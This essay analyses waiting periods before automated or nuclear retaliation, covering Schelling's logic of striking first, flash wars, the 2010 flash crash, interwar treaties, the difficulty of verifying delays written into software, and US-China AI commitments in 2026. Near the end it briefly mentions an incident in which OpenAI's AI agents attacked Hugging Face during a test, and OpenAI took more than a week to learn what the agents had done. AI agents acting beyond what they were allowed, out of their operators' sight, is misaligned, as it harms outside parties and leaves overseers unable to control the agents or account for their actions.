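In 2014, Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 senior people from policy and business play the ultimatum game. The participants, who averaged 21 years' practical experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public. If rejecting low offers is related to retaliation, experiments on students may underestimate how readily leaders retaliate. The study did not test a delay, so it can't show whether leaders would cool off faster than other people.

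Results from the public can also mislead about how leaders would respond. In the British experiments on automated nuclear threats, the public and members of Parliament disagreed about whether automation made accidents more likely. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns that the biases that affect shoppers may also affect military and civilian leaders. That seems likely, since leaders are human too, but a survey of the public cannot measure how large the effect would be in a command post.

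Students are a better stand-in for a president than for a missile-warning officer. The officer practises constantly, whereas a president may have rehearsed a nuclear decision rarely or never, and would be little better prepared than the participants. Militaries could get much better evidence about officers from their own exercises by randomly varying the waiting time, including some false alarms, and counting how many simulated attacks and false alarms the officers identified correctly.

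## Waiting periods between rivals

A waiting period also affects the opponent. If it believes that the other side's weapons can't strike for ten minutes, it has less reason to fear a sudden attack, but it also knows that it would have ten minutes to attack before those weapons could respond. Which effect matters more depends on what it could destroy in that time.

### The fear of being second

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in a 1958 paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and the man may realise that the burglar thinks so. Either could then fire in self-defence at someone who only wanted to defend himself.

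Between two states, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Both prefer peace, but if there is going to be a war, each would much rather strike first than be struck first.
2. State A thinks there is a small chance that state B will attack, perhaps because B has a reckless leader.
3. This gives A a reason to attack before B does.
4. B can work this out, so it now has to fear that A will attack out of fright, on top of any other worries it had about A.
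5. A realises that B is more frightened, and therefore more dangerous, which gives A a stronger reason to attack.

Schelling asked whether this cycle could turn a small fear into a large one. In a simple version, each side starts with a 5% fear that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear on one side adds k points on the other. Each side's fear then settles at

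5% ÷ (1 − k)

Each side ends up seeing a 10% chance of attack if k is 0.5, and a 50% chance if k is 0.9. The value of k depends largely on how much a state gains by attacking first. When that gain is small, even a frightened opponent has little reason to attack, so the cycle barely starts.

The same advantage determines how likely an enemy attack must seem before a state does better by striking first. Suppose being struck first counts as a loss of 100, and peace as no loss. If striking first reduces the loss to 20, a state does better by attacking whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that the other side is about to attack. If striking first only reduces the loss to 90, the threshold rises to 90%.

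Schelling thought that a state should want its rival's retaliatory forces, as well as its own, to be able to survive an attack, because a rival that can safely wait is less dangerous.

### When a one-sided wait invites attack

Suppose state A keeps 100 combat aircraft at three airfields, and state B's missiles would take eight minutes to reach them. With that much warning, A can get 60 aircraft into the air. If A adopts a ten-minute waiting period that covers take-off, B can destroy all 100 aircraft instead of 40, which makes a surprise attack far more attractive.

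If the wait covers only strikes on B's territory, the 60 aircraft take off as before. They can strike back two minutes after the missiles land, so B gains very little from the rule. A wait that covers only offensive steps is therefore much safer than one that also stops a state from protecting its forces.

The advantage of going first can be very large. On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours, which did much to decide the Six-Day War.

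| Forces | What the wait covers | Does it invite attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at a few known airfields | Everything, including take-off | Yes, because the attacker can destroy them all before it ends |
| The same aircraft | Only strikes across the border | Not much, if they can take off in time and land elsewhere |
| Submarines at sea | Launching missiles in retaliation | Hardly, because the attacker can't find them in time |
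| Two drone swarms at close range | Every shot | Yes, because the side that fires first may destroy most of the other |

The reassuring effect of a wait is harder to rely on. B can calculate fairly well how many aircraft it would destroy in ten minutes, but it has to take A's word that A will wait. Reassurance also works only on a frightened rival. If B wants A's territory, A's promise to respond slowly will not change that. The prospect of retaliation is then what deters B, so A's forces have to be able to survive an attack in either case.

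Forces that can survive an attack today may not be able to in ten years. The Arms Control Association thinks swarms of AI-guided reconnaissance drones could make mobile missile launchers vulnerable sooner than submarines. A state that depended on such launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. The same waiting period that had been safe for that state would then become risky.

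### Flash wars

A "flash war" is an imagined conflict in which two sides' automated systems respond to each other faster than people can follow. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, compared this danger to what happened when automated trading programs reacted to one another on the US stock market.

Imagine that two navies have armed drones in the same strait, and each navy's software answers an attack with one and a half times as many shots. After one accidental shot, the tenth reply would be about 58 shots (1.5¹⁰). If each reply takes half a second, the tenth comes within five seconds, and many drones on both sides will be destroyed before either admiral learns about the battle.

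If one navy makes its drones wait a minute before they shoot back, the same ten replies take about five minutes, because five of them include the wait. When each side is only reacting to the other, a pause by one slows both. This is a good argument for a one-sided pause, unless the other navy's drones keep firing without waiting for a reply, in which case the pausing navy would lose its drones.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

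The best evidence on the stock-market crash is the 30 September 2010 report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The E-Mini in the table is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Times are New York time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:30 pm | Prices are already falling because of worries about European government debt, and there are fewer buyers than usual |
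| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, start selling contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
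| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |

The mutual fund's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

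According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the five-second pause and more buyers appeared. The pause is the most likely reason the fall stopped then, though one crash can't prove it. The pause covered only the E-Mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

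The regulators' account may also be incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading other traders on the day of the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but an enemy could similarly use decoys to provoke another state's weapons.

### Why an exchange is a poor model for a war

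One exchange handled all E-Mini trades, so it could stop them all at once. In a conflict between two armies, each can stop only its own weapons and can't be sure that the other will stop too.

Markets also recover in ways that wars don't. When a price falls too far, a pause gives people time to buy for a profit, which pushes the price back up. Few outsiders profit from intervening between two fleets. The exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

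The length of the exchange's five-second pause also doesn't support a five-second review of lethal decisions. The exchange's computers started and ended the pause automatically, and nobody had to judge during it whether a particular order was a mistake.

The mutual fund offers militaries a better lesson, because it could have avoided much of the trouble by giving its program a minimum price, whatever other traders did. Similarly, a navy can limit how its software may respond to an attack. It might let its drones shoot down a rival's drones but require an officer's approval to attack the ship that launched them. An accident could still destroy many drones, but the software alone could not turn it into an attack on a crew.

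### States that promised to wait

Governments have tried much longer waiting periods. In 1913 and 1914, US Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan signed treaties with 30 countries, including Britain and France, although not all of the treaties came into force. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, the two countries would refer it to a five-member commission, which normally had a year to investigate and report. The countries promised not to go to war before the commission reported, but after that either could do as it liked.

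Some of the earliest treaties also barred both countries from expanding their military programmes during the investigation, unless a third country threatened them. Without this rule, one side could use a long wait to prepare for war.

The treaties never had a serious test. Germany accepted the idea but did not sign a treaty. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted to offer Germany an investigation anyway. President Wilson chose a firmer response, and Bryan resigned. The best-known use of a Bryan treaty came more than 75 years later, when a commission decided how much Chile should pay over the 1976 murder in Washington of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. The two governments had already agreed to settle the matter, so the promise to wait was not restraining either of them.

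The League of Nations, founded in 1920, had a similar rule. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, members had to submit any dispute likely to lead to a rupture to arbitration, to the League's Council or, from 1924, to a court. They could not go to war until three months after the decision or the Council's report. The Council had six months to report, so the whole wait could last nine months.

The rule had some success in October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a shooting at the border. Aristide Briand, president of the Council, reminded both governments of their duty under Article 12. The Council then told Greece to withdraw, and it did. But Greece was a small country, and Britain, France and Italy all wanted the fighting to stop.

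Stronger states ignored the League of Nations' waiting period. Japan began to occupy Manchuria in September 1931 without declaring war, and described its actions as self-defence. The League's inquiry reported about a year later, after Japan had set up a puppet state there. An officer could avoid a waiting period for military AI in the same way, by calling a strike defensive.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, while the League Council was still considering the two countries' dispute. The Council reported four days later, so the three-month wait should have lasted until January 1936. It found that Italy had broken Article 12, and League members imposed economic sanctions that left out oil. Italy had spent much of 1935 shipping troops to its neighbouring colonies, so the months of discussion had helped it prepare. Its army captured Addis Ababa in May 1936.

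Narrower rules have lasted longer. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, for example in a test. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. These rules set real minimum waits between rivals, but they are easy to accept because a test can be delayed and neither side wants its test mistaken for an attack.

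### Why a delay in software is hard to verify

A state can use a waiting period to catch its own mistakes even if no other country knows about it. To reassure a rival, the state has to show that the delay exists and will still exist in a crisis.

The delay may be a single number in the weapon's software. An engineer could change it from 600 seconds to zero almost instantly and send the new version to every connected weapon. Inspectors who had checked the code would not know whether it had since been changed. Governments would also be reluctant to show inspectors the code, since it could reveal how the weapon identifies targets and how to deceive it.

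Inspectors could partly verify a waiting period with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a program. In practice, any change to the program produces a different hash. If inspectors had confirmed that a version contained the delay, they could compare hashes later to check whether a weapon still used that version. But they would have to trust the computer that reported the hash and know that no other program could fire the weapon.

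Physical delays are easier to see and slower to remove. The times below are rough estimates.

| Delay | What inspectors could confirm | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the software | That one copy had the delay when they looked | Seconds to change, perhaps hours to send to every weapon |
| A sealed timer in the firing circuit | That nobody has broken the seal | Minutes for each weapon |
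| Ammunition stored away from the drones | That the drones on a base are unarmed | Hours, with lorries that satellites may see |
| Warheads stored away from the missiles | That the missiles they open are empty | Days or weeks for a large force |

Inspectors did this kind of work under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each country could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile it chose. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in early 2026 (Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

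Rivals can still disagree about visible measures. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Physical delays also bring back the danger that rivals will race to restore readiness in a crisis. And storing ammunition in a depot is impractical for naval drones that are patrolling a disputed strait.

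A rival may have to watch how weapons in daily use behave to judge whether they have a built-in delay. If one navy's drones have held their fire in hundreds of tense encounters, the other navy has some reason to believe the delay exists. But this is weak evidence of how the drones would behave in a war, since their owner could remove the delay on the first day.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

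Governments have made several commitments since 2024 on military AI or on AI and nuclear weapons, but none sets a minimum time between a machine's recommendation and the action.

| Date | Commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | The United States and China affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement |
| 1 December 2025 | A UN resolution demands human control of nuclear command systems | Not binding |
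| 25 September 2026 | The United States announces that it and China will set up a channel for AI incidents | Still in development in mid-November |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken, according to a US official |

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement, but he counts the matching accounts as a win by the standards of US-China arms control. Chris McGuire, another former US official in the discussion, adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

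The sentence is narrower than the commitment the United States made on its own in 2022, which also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision. A leader who spent 20 seconds approving an AI system's recommendation to launch would arguably still have made the decision. Neither country could easily check that the other was complying because, as Vaddi points out, both keep their military uses of AI secret. Scharre and Depp (2026) call the statement a valuable first step, which seems fair as long as nobody treats it as a safeguard.

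The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) comes closer to addressing time. In it, member states express concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows". The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies to ensure it, but it doesn't specify how long the people in control should have to decide.

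The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia had both voted against it in committee. France had too, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, even though the resolution notes France's long-standing policy of human control. A government may therefore vote against the resolution just because it doesn't want the UN to supervise its nuclear forces, and not because it wants machines to make the decision.

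Talks on other autonomous weapons have been slow too. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise that it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a rule. If a treaty did include a minimum wait, the states with the fastest weapons would probably insist on exempting those weapons.

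Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The wording defines neither "major" nor "involved". A drone battle in a strait might start too small to count as a major operation, so the agreement might not apply until the battle had escalated.

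Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin on 19 November. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Calling the other side

The planned US-China incident channel could make a waiting period more useful by giving a reviewer another way to check a warning. An officer with ten minutes to decide could ask whether the other side had lost control of a drone. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a government could also use the channel to explain that the AI agents had been running a test and nobody had ordered an attack.

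Both governments confirmed the plan in September, though the American version refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on 12 November as still being developed.

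"Promptly" could mean minutes or days, and a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its own agents had done, so even an honest government might have had nothing useful to say for days.

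Someone also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. An agreement could require a duty officer to answer within, say, two minutes at any hour. The rule would not oblige either side to tell the truth, but it would be easy to check, unlike a delay hidden in software. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long sent each other hourly test messages.
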